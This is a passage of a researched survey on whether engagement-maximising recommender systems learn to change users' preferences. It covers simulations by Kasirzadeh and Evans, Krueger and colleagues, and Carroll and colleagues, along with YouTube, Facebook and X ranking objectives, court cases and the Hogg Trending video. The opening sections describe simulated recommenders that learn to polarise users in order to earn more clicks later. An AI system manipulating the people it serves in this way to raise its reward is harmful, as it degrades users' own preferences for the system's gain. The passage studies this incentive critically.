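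A recommender can get more clicks by tampering with its users. Suppose it has already identified the user as the strongly left-wing one. Thirty left-wing posts would get 12 clicks on average. If eight right-wing posts were enough to push the user to the limit, those eight would get 0.8 clicks and the remaining 22 left-wing posts would get 16.5, for a total of 17.3.

Kasirzadeh and Evans trained their recommender with Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the long-run value of each action. With left-wing users, it spent roughly the first quarter of the session learning their preferences. It then showed them mostly right-wing posts, though they clicked on few of them, and switched to left-wing posts for the second half. It did the reverse with right-wing users. The centrist user, whom opposing posts did not affect, got posts that matched their initial tastes. The same pattern appeared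 with partisan users who were not part of the training.

A much cruder policy, which chose at random for the first ten posts and then stuck with the most successful source, earned a similar reward. Kasirzadeh and Evans find this worrying, because training produced a policy that tampers even though a safer one would have done about as well. But around a third of those random posts came from the opposing side, so the crude policy also polarised partisans, though less. The comparison therefore doesn't show how much the tampering added to the reward.

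The simulation is also very different from a real feed. Kasirzadeh and Evans chose a simple form of Q-learning because it provably converges on the best policy, but the versions suited to industrial scale don't have that guarantee. They acknowledge that their result establishes that a recommender can exploit tampering, but provides much less information about how this would look on a real platform.

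### Shorter horizons and penalties

If looking ahead creates the incentive, a designer might try to remove it by making the system consider only immediate results. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, found that this can fail. Auto-induced distributional shift is a change that an algorithm causes in its own inputs, for instance by altering what users want or by driving away users who are hard to predict. They call an incentive to cause such a shift "hidden" if the algorithm would not learn to act on it even with unlimited training, and "revealed" if it would.

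Krueger and colleagues tested this with a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which a learner plays against its own previous move. Defecting gains half a point now but loses a full point in the next round. A learner that counts only the current round should defect, and learners with ordinary training did. They then added population-based training, which runs many learners side by side and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. In large populations the learners often cooperated, although each still trained only on its immediate reward. Learners that happened to cooperate had higher scores, so they were more likely to be copied.

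A learner can also respond to the incentive without selection. Q-learning set to optimize only the current round's reward kept cooperating in three of five runs. The learner usually repeated its previous move, so it tended to be cooperating when it received the higher rewards that its earlier cooperation had produced.

Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news site where each story at the top of the page increases the user's interest in its topic, and where users return more often if they like what they see. Population-based training made the site's predictions more accurate, but it also changed users' interests faster and further, and the mix of users shifted sooner. When the two methods were equally accurate, it caused more change than ordinary training only if accuracy was above 60%. Weaker learners apparently couldn't use the incentive to change users. Krueger and colleagues stress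 that they built the simulation so that users would change, so the experiment tests whether a training method increases that change. They tried to remove the incentive by rotating learners among copies of the environment, so that none would benefit from its own earlier influence. This mostly worked in the simple tests but not on the news site.

A/B tests at real companies may have a similar effect. If a test runs for weeks, a version that happens to make its users more inclined to click has an advantage, even if its software predicts only the next click. Krueger and colleagues did not study this, and the advantage could easily be too small to decide which version wins.

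Another approach is to let the system plan ahead but penalise it for changing people. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan, Russell and colleagues (2022) proposed a way for a company to do this before releasing a new recommender. Their method trains a model on records of what users saw and chose, infers the preferences behind those choices, and simulates how the same users' preferences would change under the new system.

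The company then needs a standard for which changes are acceptable. Carroll and colleagues use two: the preferences people started with, and the preferences they would have developed with a random feed, which stands in for having no recommender. They score the items users chose by each standard and train the recommender to maximize engagement plus both scores. The table gives their results for 1,000 simulated sessions, with training and scoring based on the users' true preferences.

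| Recommender | Engagement | Same items scored by initial preferences | Same items scored by random-feed preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-horizon | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Myopic with penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 |
| Long-horizon with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

Planning ahead raised engagement by 31%, but the items users ended up choosing had roughly no value by their original preferences. The myopic system pushed users in the same direction, though less strongly. The penalty largely prevented the shift in the long-horizon system but reduced its engagement by about 30%. That left it with less engagement than the myopic system it was supposed to improve on, so few companies would agree with Carroll and colleagues that the loss is slight. The penalty also worked when the researchers trained the recommender on inferred preferences, which are all a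 real company would have.

Deciding which changes to penalize is harder. Someone who discovers opera through a feed has drifted from their initial preferences, as has someone who discovers a conspiracy theory. Carroll and colleagues accept that their method will flag harmless changes, and they don't want a system that tries to keep people as they are. Kasirzadeh and Evans object on similar grounds to an older proposal, which would reward a system according to a fixed model of the user's tastes. Under that proposal, a person who became interested in politics on their own would keep getting a feed based on their old tastes.

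These simulated users also chose less randomly in some regions of preference space, which made them easier to serve there. The simulation therefore assumes Russell's premise about predictability. Carroll and colleagues say that they picked a setting in which reinforcement learning would manipulate preferences, and that the extent of such manipulation in practice "has yet to be measured". Russell coauthored the paper, which came three years after *Human Compatible* had described the damage as already under way.

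### The dispute over evidence and intention

In *Is there evidence that recommender systems are changing users' preferences?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, zdgroff (2021) asked what Russell's claim was based on. The post accepts that a sufficiently sophisticated system would behave as he describes. But people are hard to change, and zdgroff expected any gain from making them more predictable to be too small to detect, or far smaller than the gain from showing them what they already want. Introducing someone to a new YouTube channel might make their next ten clicks easier to predict, but that could be because they now know the channel exists, not because their preferences have changed.

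Ozzie Gooen, replying, thought information and preferences were hard to separate, and asked which of the two a disagreement about abortion would be about. Gooen also suggested a more ordinary mechanism. Partisan news seems to change the people who watch a lot of it, so a recommender that steers people towards it will change them too. This would be a reason to worry about recommenders even if the software gains nothing from the change.

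A commenter, reallyeli, offered a simpler explanation of extreme feeds. People click on extreme political content, so software that maximises clicks shows it to them, which may make them more radical and lead them to click on more of it. This explanation matches the last row of the horizon table and predicts much the same feed as Russell's theory. Another commenter, nora, replied that there is strong pressure towards the behaviour Russell describes if preferences are malleable and the software is powerful enough to detect this, and thought both conditions were probably met. In reallyeli's view, no observations favoured Russell's theory over the simpler explanation.

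The argument then turned to whether an algorithm can radicalise people "intentionally". SamClarke doubted that any deployed model has goals. Training keeps whichever model scores best, and if changing users raises the score, it doesn't matter whether the model intends to change them. In response, reallyeli dropped the word and asked why training had selected this model over others. In particular, reallyeli asked whether training would have produced a model that showed fewer extreme posts if those posts did not make people more predictable, and guessed that it would not, because extreme posts also get immediate clicks.

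Kasirzadeh and Evans's definition of exploitation depends on almost the same counterfactual. Whether that counterfactual holds is a better question than whether the system intends to change its users, because an experimenter can answer it without deciding whether software has a mind. One test that reallyeli proposed would offer the system a choice between an item with a high chance of a click and a less clickable item that polarises those who do click. A system that reliably chose the second would be giving up immediate clicks, which the simpler explanation can't account for. zdgroff proposed giving a recommender to one group and not another, then comparing how predictable the two groups had become. That could show that recommenders change people, but not that the software had learned to change them to get more clicks later. Nobody in the thread could point to a test of either kind on a real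 product.

### Reinforcement learning on real platforms

Some platforms use software designed to increase engagement beyond the next click. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) calls YouTube's system "the cleanest public case". *Top-K Off-Policy Correction for a REINFORCE Recommender System* (Chen, Beutel and colleagues, 2018) says the system counts rewards over the next 4 to 10 hours. It was one of many programs that gathered candidate videos for the ranking model. In a live test, adapting its training to account for YouTube recommending many videos at once raised viewing time by 0.85%. YouTube engineers have also tried ranking the homepage by predicted engagement over a period of days, and in a three-week test, users spent longer per session.

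The way such systems learn makes elaborate plans hard for them to find. Kasirzadeh and Evans could let their recommender try anything on simulated users, but YouTube's learned mostly from records of what earlier systems had shown. Chen and colleagues credited each recommendation with the viewing that followed it. To keep the estimates stable, they did not fully correct for what the new system would have recommended afterwards. A plan that shows unpopular posts first and exploits the changed user later would get full credit only if the older systems had happened to follow it. *Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval using REINFORCE with Multi-Step Off-Policy Correction* (2026) extends the correction over several steps, but its system learns only from past records and optimises single sessions.

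Planning ahead can help a recommender increase engagement. *RecoMind* (2025) tested reinforcement learning against a one-step policy on 40 million users of a video platform, and views of at least ten seconds rose by 15.8%. The system planned only within a session, so there was little time for users' politics to change. The Chinese video company Kuaishou instead tried to maximise the lifelong value of the relationship between a user and a creator. *Reinforce Lifelong Interaction Value of User-Author Pairs for Large-Scale Recommendation Systems* (2025) reports that a two-month test on a fifth of its short-video users raised watch time by 0.131% and weekly retention by 0.021%, which counts as a large gain at that scale. Finding better items, ordering them better or changing users would each raise all these numbers, so we can't tell from them which of these the systems did.

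Pinterest, where users save and browse images, has concluded that optimising directly for long-term retention is difficult. Wang, Ryzner and colleagues (2026), in *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning*, explain that return visits are rare and delayed, and that it is hard to tell which recommendation caused them. They tried to predict which occasional users would become regulars from what those users did on a single day. Their model scored between 0.65 and 0.70 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. If a company has this much trouble predicting from a day's activity whether someone will come back, zdgroff's point about noise is serious.

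Pinterest instead rewards behaviour within a session that tends to precede a return visit, such as saving pins or following a chain of related ones, and penalises pins that people open and leave within a second. It now uses these rewards in its home feed, search, related pins and notifications. An earlier Pinterest system, described in *Save, Revisit, Retain* (2025), predicted whether users would come back to a saved pin within a week, and in a two-month test it increased clicks on revisited pins by about 1%. Neither approach requires software that plans weeks ahead. But Wang and colleagues chose their rewards because they predict retention, so that choice may reintroduce some of the long-term incentive, much as selecting learners did in Krueger and colleagues' experiments.

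There is even less data on whether users' preferences have changed. HackerNoon's *Ensuring Ethical AI* reports a study of more than 50,000 Amazon customers, which found that changing their preferences had become harder over time, as measured by "barrier to exit". Calculating this measure biased the sample, so the researchers could not generalise to all Amazon customers. A rise in the measure also would not show that Amazon's software had gained from it.

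### What is proved and what is untested

Part of Russell's claim is an easy theorem. If a system maximises total clicks over several rounds, and some sequence of recommendations that changes the user gets more clicks than any sequence that doesn't, then the best policy changes the user. This applies to any change that produces more clicks, political or not, and a new enthusiasm for birdwatching might produce more than extremism would. The theorem also assumes a perfect optimiser, which real training only approximates.

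Nobody has shown that a deployed recommender found and used a sequence of recommendations that made users more profitable by changing them, or that the most profitable change was towards extreme views. The simulations can't show this, because their designers decided in advance how users would respond. A platform could test for it by finding recommendations that its long-horizon model ranks highly despite a lower chance of an immediate click. It would show these to a random group of users, then survey that group and a control group some months later. No platform is known to have published such a test.

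Even if Russell's account is wrong about the mechanism, recommenders could still radicalise people, because a myopic system will promote extreme posts whenever they are popular. Audits can check whether feeds promote such posts, and experiments that switch ranking off can measure whether users' attitudes change. Neither method can settle whether a recommender gains by changing its users.

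## Company records of changed objectives at YouTube, Facebook and X

YouTube, Facebook and X have each changed the measure their ranking systems maximise, usually after staff noticed a fault in the old one. Engineering papers and company posts about these changes describe the systems as their makers want outsiders to see them. Leaked memos and court exhibits show what staff told one another, but a leaker or a lawyer chose which ones to release.

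### YouTube's move from clicks to watch time

Until 2012 YouTube ranked videos largely by how many people clicked on them. A click on a misleading thumbnail counted even if the viewer left after five seconds. In March of that year YouTube began favouring watch time in its suggested videos, and it later did the same in search. YouTube described the results of its test of the new search ranking as "less clicking, more watching".

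The company has given two reasons for the change. A spokeswoman told Fortune (2019) that it was meant to reduce clickbait. In a 2012 post, YouTube gave a commercial reason. People were watching over 4 billion hours of YouTube a month, but the average household watched several hours of television every day, so the site had "a lot of growing to do". The two aims were compatible, since viewers who feel misled by a thumbnail tend to leave.

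The change reduced use of the site at first. Softpedia reported that views began to fall in January 2012 and that total time on the site fell too, while the average viewing time per video rose from 3.39 to 3.95 minutes. Views must have dropped by more than 14% for total time to fall while each view lasted 17% longer. YouTube kept the new objective anyway. Watch time later grew by 50% a year, according to Business Insider's *The 'terrifying' moment in 2012 when YouTube changed its entire philosophy*, and by early 2017 the company was reporting a billion hours a day, up from roughly 130 million in 2012.

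Covington and Adams (2016), in *Deep Neural Networks for YouTube Recommendations*, described how the ranker predicted watch time. It used logistic regression, a method that normally learns the odds of a click, meaning clicks divided by the times people saw the video and did not click. The engineers made each click count in proportion to the time watched. Each showing without a click still counted once, so the model learned

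odds = total minutes watched / showings without a click

Suppose YouTube shows each of two videos 1,000 times.

| | Clicks | Minutes per click | Total minutes | Minutes per showing | Learned odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misleading thumbnail | 100 | 0.5 | 50 | 0.05 | 50/900 = **0.06** |
| Honest thumbnail | 40 | 5 | 200 | 0.20 | 200/960 = **0.21** |

The misleading video ranks first by clicks and second by the learned odds. The odds are close to the expected minutes per showing when clicks are rare, but if half of all viewers clicked, the odds would be double the expected minutes.

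Watch time is also a flawed measure of what viewers value. Someone who loves a three-minute song adds less watch time than someone who sits through ten minutes of a rant and regrets it. Critics inside and outside YouTube told Fortune that the focus on watch time rewarded outlandish and offensive videos. YouTube also used such figures to decide how to pay staff, so an employee who objected to the metric was arguing against a target that colleagues worked towards.

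### Satisfaction surveys and borderline content

YouTube added a second kind of measure by asking people about videos they had watched. Cristos Goodrow, a vice-president of engineering there, explained the method in a company post in 2021. Viewers rate a video from one to five stars, and only time spent on videos with four or five stars counts as "valued watchtime". Few viewers answer, so YouTube trains a model on their ratings to predict the rest. The ranker uses these predictions of stated preference, which are still a proxy but can help distinguish videos that viewers valued from videos they only watched.

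YouTube engineers published a second ranking paper in 2019. Their model predicted several kinds of behaviour for each candidate video, some reflecting engagement (such as clicks and time watched) and others satisfaction (such as likes and ratings). The final score was a weighted combination of these predictions, and engineers tuned the weights by hand. The paper also dealt with a flaw in the training data. People click on the top video partly because it is at the top, so a ranker trained on those clicks will favour videos it already ranked highly. The engineers gave the model each video's position during training, so that it could learn how position alone affects clicks, and withheld the position when ranking new videos. They did not publish the weights, so readers cannot tell from the paper how much satisfaction counted towards the score.

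In January 2019 YouTube also said it would recommend less "borderline" content, meaning videos that come close to breaking its rules, and fewer videos that could misinform people in harmful ways. Its examples included false cures for serious illnesses and claims that the earth is flat. Human evaluators judged sample videos using written guidelines, and YouTube used their judgements to train a classifier that the ranker could use. People could still find the videos by searching or subscribing.

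YouTube reported in December 2019 that, in the United States, watch time of such content from recommendations of channels people did not subscribe to had fallen by 70% on average. The fall is large, but YouTube chose the definition and the metric, and did not publish the classifier's error rate. The figure also excludes viewing that came from searches or subscriptions. YouTube's managers added a specific penalty for these videos, which shows that they did not think the general objective, even with surveys in it, would deal with them unaided. This is an example of what Stray and colleagues described as fixing one problem at a time.

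That spring YouTube was still working on the objective. Fortune reported that the company planned a metric called "quality watch time" but had not yet decided how it would work or how it would affect creators. YouTube declined to comment. It has since told creators in its guidance that the goal is to help viewers find videos they want to watch and to maximise their long-term satisfaction. Outsiders can't check how the company turns that goal into a ranking score.

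### Facebook's "meaningful social interactions"

Much more is known about Facebook because Frances Haugen, a product manager, copied thousands of internal pages before she left in 2021. *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021) uses these pages to reconstruct the company's largest change of objective.

In January 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, announced that the News Feed would favour interaction with friends and family over passive viewing, especially of video, because research suggested it was worse for people's well-being. He predicted that time spent on Facebook would fall. Internal memos and training videos show a second motive. Comments, likes and reshares had declined through 2017, people were writing fewer posts of their own, and staff feared users would eventually drift away. Zuckerberg's public reason may well have been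 sincere. An employee in a training video gave both reasons, saying the company had an ethical duty not to turn users into zombies, and that "people will probably leave the app if it's bad for them".

Facebook called the new measure "meaningful social interactions", or MSI, and counted it in points.

| Interaction | Points |
|---|---|
| Like | 1 |
| Emoji reaction, reshare without text, reply to an invitation | 5 |
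| Significant comment, message or reshare, RSVP | 30 |

Multipliers then adjusted the points according to whether the people involved were friends, members of the same group or strangers. The points in the table did not depend on what a comment said, so "Congratulations on the baby, we must visit" from a friend and a paragraph of abuse from a stranger differed only in the multiplier, if both were long enough to count as significant.

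That autumn Jonah Peretti, who ran the publisher BuzzFeed, complained to Facebook about this. His example was a BuzzFeed list of things that "almost all white people" are guilty of saying, which drew 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, many of them from people attacking BuzzFeed or arguing with each other about race. If all those comments counted as significant, they were worth 480,000 points before multipliers, and the shares at least another 65,000. A post that drew only likes would have needed more than half a million of them to match it. Peretti wrote that his staff felt pressure "to make bad content or underperform".

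Facebook's tests in August 2018 showed that the change had worked by the company's measures. Time spent fell, as Zuckerberg had predicted, but the decline in comments slowed and the number of people using Facebook each day mostly improved. One memo also recorded a benefit to users, who found posts from close connections more meaningful than posts from distant acquaintances. But in repeated surveys that summer, many users said the quality of their feeds had gone down, so Facebook's staff knew within months that the company's measures did not match users' stated preferences.

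#### What staff found about anger

Data scientists at Facebook wrote that misinformation, "toxicity" and violent content were "inordinately prevalent" among reshared posts, which the new formula favoured. Political parties told the company that they were adapting to the change. One Polish party's social media team estimated that it had shifted their posts from half negative to 80% negative. Parties in Spain said they tried not to attack their opponents harshly, but that "you use what works". Facebook's researchers heard similar complaints from Taiwan and India.

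This is good evidence that some professionals believed angry posts did better and acted on that belief, but weaker evidence of how large the effect was. A political party has an interest in blaming an algorithm for its own nastiness, and BuzzFeed had a reason to blame it too, having lost 13% of its traffic in the first half of 2018. Hagey and Horwitz also cite a 43% rise in insults and threats on public Spanish Facebook pages about social and political issues, but the count starts with the clashes over Catalan independence in autumn 2017, which came before the new formula and could have produced a rise on their own.

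Facebook had introduced the emoji reactions "love", "haha", "wow", "sad" and "angry" as alternatives to the like. Merrill and Oremus (2021), in *Five points for anger, one for a ‘like’*, found that from 2017 the ranking formula counted each reaction as five likes. Facebook reasoned that a reaction takes a little more effort than a like and so is a stronger sign of the reader's interest. One employee warned at the time that this could produce a "higher ratio of controversial than agreeable content", according to The Week's *Facebook reportedly gave the angry emoji 5 times as much weight*.

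The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, objected that people used "love" 25 to 30 times as often as "angry", so "love" did far more to promote posts. This is a fair reply to the claim that Facebook specially rewarded anger, but it doesn't show which posts gained. A hundred "angry" reactions lifted a post as much as five hundred likes. If those reactions were concentrated on a small class of inflammatory posts, those posts got a large boost regardless of how often people used "love" elsewhere on the site.

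Facebook lowered the weight in stages and set it to zero for "angry" in 2020. Its data scientists then found that users saw less misinformation and less disturbing content, while their activity on the site did not change. This is the most informative result in the leaked files, because the company changed one weight and observed the effect. It is also evidence that such repairs don't always reduce engagement.

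#### The repair that Zuckerberg limited

Staff made a similar proposal about reshares. Part of the formula, "downstream MSI", raised a post in someone's feed if the software predicted that other people would comment on it and share it after that person reshared it. Suppose a post about a health scare gets 2 points for the user's own likely reactions and 10 for the predicted downstream activity, while a friend's holiday photo gets 4 and 1. The health scare ranks higher, with 12 points to 5, but without the downstream part the photo would rank higher, with 4 points to 2.

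Facebook reduced this part for civic and health posts in the spring of 2020, after early tests showed that doing so helped limit false content. Anna Stepanov, who led the team working on these problems, asked Zuckerberg to extend the change to other subjects. According to her memo on their April 2020 meeting, he was open to testing it but would not launch it "if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact".

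MSI began as a stand-in for the quality of people's interactions, but by the time of that meeting the company would adopt a fix for those interactions only if its effect on MSI was acceptable. The company had not planned in January 2018 for Polish parties to go negative. After April 2020, however, it kept the remaining downstream boost by choice. Staff had reported the problem and tested a remedy, and Zuckerberg had made the decision, so the company had been warned about any harm the boost went on to do. The memo is Stepanov's account of what Zuckerberg said, though, and the published reports don't give the size of the expected loss in MSI. The decision would look different if that loss was 0.1% rather than 10%.

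Facebook's spokesman Andy Stone replied that a ranking change was not the source of the world's divisions, some of which had been growing for decades before Facebook existed. That is true, but the claim in the memos was only that the formula rewarded divisive posts. Lars Backstrom, a vice-president of engineering, came closer to conceding this. He said that any optimisation gets exploited in some way, and that Facebook had a team to find and limit the damage. In August 2021 Facebook announced that it was expanding tests that gave less weight to predicted comments and shares on political posts. Backstrom said that for such subjects the downsides of engagement metrics outweighed the benefits.

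Facebook ran tests constantly, but Haugen's files contain memos about tests far more often than complete results. She was looking for evidence of harm, and reporters then picked the most striking pages, so memos about changes that went well were less likely to be reported. Nobody can therefore estimate from the files how often Facebook's ranking changes backfired, but this selection doesn't weaken the evidence that named people knew particular things on particular dates.

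Facebook has since begun to collect stated preferences directly. Its parent company, Meta, announced in *Your Algorithm, Your Words* (2026) that users can type what they want more or less of, and a language model will adjust their recommendations within the same session. The ranker still infers interests from what people like, comment on and watch, along with thousands of other signals. Meta does not disclose what happens when a user's request conflicts with their behavior, such as when someone asks for less celebrity gossip but keeps clicking on it.

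### The weights X has published

X has published more of its ranking formula than any other large platform, though it took three years to do so in a usable form. The 2023 release included weights for the main predicted actions. The 2025 release set all 30 ranking weights to zero, and the company substitutes the real values when the software runs. heise online's *X Releases Timeline Algorithm* covered a rewritten version in January 2026, when X's owner, Elon Musk, called the algorithm "dumb" and said it needed massive improvement. X released working weights with the new code on 13 August 2026, and *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* (Antipov, 2026) lists them.

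| Predicted action | Weight in 2023 | Weight in August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Repost | 1 | 1 |
| Reply | 13.5 | 5 |
| Quote | none published | 5 |
| Follow the author | none published | 4 |
| Copy the link to share it | none published | 20 |
| Report the post | −369 | −234 |

X's 2023 formula resembled Facebook's. A reply was worth 27 likes, and a reply that the post's author then engaged with was worth 150. Jeff Allen, a former Facebook data scientist who drew attention to the weights, called them very similar to MSI in a post quoted by CSMaP, a research centre at New York University. X had adopted a similar emphasis on conversation five years after Facebook did, and well over a year after the press had reported the results at Facebook.

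The weights apply to the predicted probability of each action, not to counts. When they came out in August, people calculated that one report cancels 468 likes, and X added a note to the code the next day to correct them. On average, a report is more than a thousand times less likely than a like. If the chance of a like is 1%, it adds 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.005 to the score. A chance of a report one-thousandth as large subtracts 234 × 0.00001 = 0.0023, less than half of what the chance of a like added. Likewise, without knowing how often people copy links, nobody can say whether the 20 points for copying a link dominate the feed or hardly matter.

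According to X's note, a report counts only if the post appeared in the reporting user's home feed, and it affects mainly what the software recommends to people who behave like that user. A group that follows a link from a chat to report a post should therefore have little effect on its ranking.

Li and Gao tested the effect of cutting the reply weight from 13.5 to 5 by rebuilding the 2023 ranker, training it on posts about the 2024 US election and simulating how posts spread. The new weights barely changed the order of posts (the correlation between the old and new orders was 0.995) and had no statistically significant effect on the advantage of posts linking to unreliable sites. About three-quarters of the 2,083 other sets of weights they tried increased that advantage.

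Li and Gao's explanation is that posts with unreliable links get more of their engagement from quick reactions. Among posts with equal total engagement, replies made up 33% of all replies, reposts and quotes on unreliable posts, compared with 46% on reliable ones. Because the score treats different kinds of engagement as interchangeable ("engagement fungibility"), many reposts can make up for few replies. Li and Gao suggest reducing the whole score of any post that is unlikely to get replies or quotes. In the simulation, this cut unreliable posts' share of exposure by about 3% to 8%, depending on how strict the threshold was. The effect is modest, and the change would reward posts that start furious arguments, which is a concern given Facebook's experience. They measured the reliability of links, and a post that links to a reliable newspaper can still provoke many angry replies.

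#### Payment and other adjustments

Some of the code X has published serves aims other than engagement. Bekavac and Mayer found that the 2023 code boosted posts by subscribers who paid for a blue checkmark, multiplying their scores by 4 for followers and by 2 for everyone else. For people who followed both accounts, a subscriber's post with a score of 1 would have ranked above a non-subscriber's post with a score of 3. The commercial aim is clear, since X was selling subscriptions and the code gave buyers more reach. The 2025 code no longer runs these multipliers. It passes the author's checkmark to the prediction model, which could raise or lower the post by an amount that outsiders can't see.

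The August 2026 settings multiply the scores of posts from strangers by 0.75. They also boost some posts by authors with up to 1,000 followers, aiming to place them around 15th or 16th in the feed. An engagement formula alone would tend to neglect such authors because it has so little data about them. The boost is a small, documented case of the exploration that Besbes and colleagues recommended on theoretical grounds.

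Musk has also described faults that would not show up in a list of ranking weights. In November 2026 he apologised for the number of poor videos in people's feeds and said that X had been counting viewing time on iPhones twice, according to Playtech's *Musk își cere scuze pentru videoclipurile proaste care au invadat rețeaua*. A four-second pause on a video would have been recorded as eight. The objective had not changed, and presumably neither had the model, but the data overstated how much iPhone users liked video. Musk did not say how long this had gone on or how many people it affected. In July X had fixed another fault, which may have pushed up posts from accounts that users did not follow, according to MediaPost's *X* (2026). These effects were unintended, so a change in the feed does not necessarily reflect a deliberate policy.

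Along with that repair, X made two changes in July that suggest how far the feed had moved from the accounts people had chosen. It began giving priority to posts from mutual followers, which Hutchinson (2026), in *X boosts the posts of users’ mutuals*, thought should not have been necessary. Moon (2026), in *X's algorithm will finally prioritize replies from people you already follow*, reported a similar change for replies.

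Then in October Musk announced models that predict how long people will look at a post and whether they will read it to the end. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Changes X Algorithm Again To Focus on Read Time* notes that X has not disclosed how much these predictions will count, and that a heated argument can hold attention just as well as a useful explanation. The change is roughly the one YouTube made in 2012. Musk announced it two months after a Stanford study, discussed in a later section, concluded that X's feed wrongly treats outrage as interest.

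Publishing code lets outsiders check some of this. Before the August release, X had outside researchers train and run its scoring system, according to ETV Bharat's *X Open-Sources Recommendation Algorithm On GitHub And Launches In-App Shadowban Checker* (2026). This shows that the code works, but not that X uses the same code and settings to produce users' feeds. Bekavac and Mayer point out that outsiders can't confirm this for any published code.

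### What courts and regulators have established

Lawsuits can reveal internal records that companies haven't published and employees haven't leaked. US families, school districts and states have sued Meta, YouTube, TikTok and Snap over harm to young users. A brief for the school districts, made public in November 2025, quotes Meta documents about a 2020 study called Project Mercury. People who stopped using Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety and loneliness, and Meta then ended the research. The plaintiffs allege that Meta buried evidence that its product causes harm. Meta says it ended the research because the method was flawed.

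The documents establish that Meta's researchers had this result in 2020. That the company suppressed it is an allegation. The study compared using Facebook with not using it, so it can't show that ranking was responsible, and participants who knew they had stopped using Facebook may have reported feeling better because they expected to. The same brief quotes employees joking that Instagram is a drug and that they are its pushers, but the joke reveals little about what the ranker maximised.

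Exhibits from a trial in Los Angeles in early 2026 include emails from 2014 and 2015 in which Zuckerberg set goals of raising the time people spent in the company's apps by double-digit percentages. He testified that Meta had since stopped setting such goals. The timing is consistent with the 2018 announcement, in which the company accepted a fall in time spent, although the MSI memos show that it replaced those goals with a different engagement target.

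In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent towards a young woman who had used their apps since childhood, and awarded her $6 million. A New Mexico jury had just ordered Meta to pay $375 million for misleading people about how safe its platforms were for children. Both juries heard evidence from both sides, so their verdicts carry more weight than a complaint or a brief. But the Los Angeles jury judged the design of whole products, including features such as endless scrolling and notifications, so its verdict does not show how much ranking contributed to the harm. The case also concerned only one woman, so it cannot be used to estimate the effect on teenagers in general.

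The main law in Europe is the Digital Services Act, which requires platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess and reduce the risks they pose to society, including any that come from the design of their recommender systems. To enforce it, the European Commission first opens an investigation. It may then issue preliminary findings, which the company can contest, before deciding whether the company broke the law.

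X has been through all of these stages, but over other matters. The Commission issued preliminary findings in July 2024 and fined the company €120 million in December 2025. Bekavac and Mayer list the three breaches: the misleading design of the paid checkmark, an inadequate record of advertisements, and obstacles to researchers seeking data. None of them concerned how X ranks posts, so the fine does not prove that X's algorithm is harmful. In January 2026, the Commission widened its investigation to cover X's recommender and the switch to a system based on Grok, the language model made by Musk's company xAI.

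The Commission went further with TikTok, finding on a preliminary basis in February 2026 that the app's addictive design broke the law. It cited the personalised recommender, endless scrolling, autoplay and notifications, and said TikTok had disregarded signs of compulsive use, such as how long minors spent on the app at night. TikTok rejected the findings, which set out the Commission's case before the company had fully answered it. If the signs of compulsive use were in TikTok's own data, the charge is close to the one that the leaked memos support against Facebook, that staff could see a harm in data they already collected.

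Regulators have one advantage over leakers and litigants, because the Act lets them require a large platform to explain the design and logic of its recommender. The Act also lets approved researchers request unpublished data from the company. Bekavac and Mayer have drawn up the requests they would make to X. One is for the scores of matched posts with the author's checkmark switched on and off, which would show how much a subscription still increases a post's reach.

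## How a false video reached the top of YouTube's Trending list

Until 2025, YouTube's Trending page ranked popular videos in one list for everyone in the same country. On the morning of 21 February 2018, the top video on the American list had a caption calling David Hogg an actor. Hogg was 17 and had survived a school shooting a week earlier. YouTube took the video down within hours and briefly explained what had gone wrong.

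### From a local news report to number one

On 14 February 2018, a gunman killed 17 people at Marjory Stoneman Douglas High School in Parkland, Florida. Within hours, Alex Jones, who ran the conspiracy site InfoWars, suggested on his radio show that gun-control advocates were using the students as pawns. David Hogg and other students soon went on television to call for tighter gun laws. On 20 February, InfoWars reported that it had found Hogg in a Los Angeles news item from 2017, supposedly a sign that he was a Californian hired to play a victim. Facebook users shared that article more than 50,000 times, according to KHOU, a Houston television station.

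The footage was real and came from a local CBS station's interview with Hogg. He had spent part of the summer in Los Angeles, where he filmed an argument between a friend and a lifeguard, and the station interviewed him about it. On the same Tuesday as the InfoWars report, a YouTube user called "mike m.", who had fewer than 1,000 followers, uploaded a copy with the description "DAVID HOGG THE ACTOR….". KHOU calls the upload a re-edit, but a Washington Post article republished by NDTV describes it as the news report itself.

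The next morning the video was at number two with 174,000 views, according to Vice's *The #1 Trending Video on YouTube Right Now*. Vice soon updated the article because the video had reached number one. A HuffPost reporter drew attention to the video at 9:43 a.m. Eastern time. Around noon, when it had more than 200,000 views, YouTube announced that it had removed the video "as soon as we became aware of it", according to BuzzFeed News's *YouTube Blamed Its "System"*. The gap of over two hours suggests that no one at YouTube was checking the top of the list, though the company's statement could still be true, since nobody outside knows when its staff saw the complaints.

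### How Trending chose its videos

Software picked the videos at that time, with no human selection. BuzzFeed News reported that it ranked them by view count, how fast views were growing and the video's age. That September, YouTube told Tubefilter (2018) that the ranking also depended on where views came from and that the list changed every 15 minutes. In a later version of its Help page, YouTube specified that the sources of views included those outside the site, and added a comparison with the channel's other recent uploads. It did not publish a formula.

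Growth matters because a list ordered by total views would hardly change from day to day. But ranking by growth can favour a sudden burst of attention over a large audience. A video that goes from 5,000 views to 170,000 in a day has multiplied its audience 34 times. A film trailer that goes from 2 million to 3 million has gained about six times as many viewers but grown by only half. Goncalves and Ng collected Trending lists from 104 countries between 2022 and 2025 and found, in *Global YouTube Trending Dataset (2022-2025)*, that the median video had about 438,000 views when it first appeared. The Hogg video was at number two with well under half that number. The years and countries differ, so the comparison is loose, but it fits YouTube's statement that videos could rank above others with more views. If the software in 2018 already compared videos with their channel's usual uploads, that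 would also have helped mike m., because 174,000 views is far more than a channel that size would normally get.

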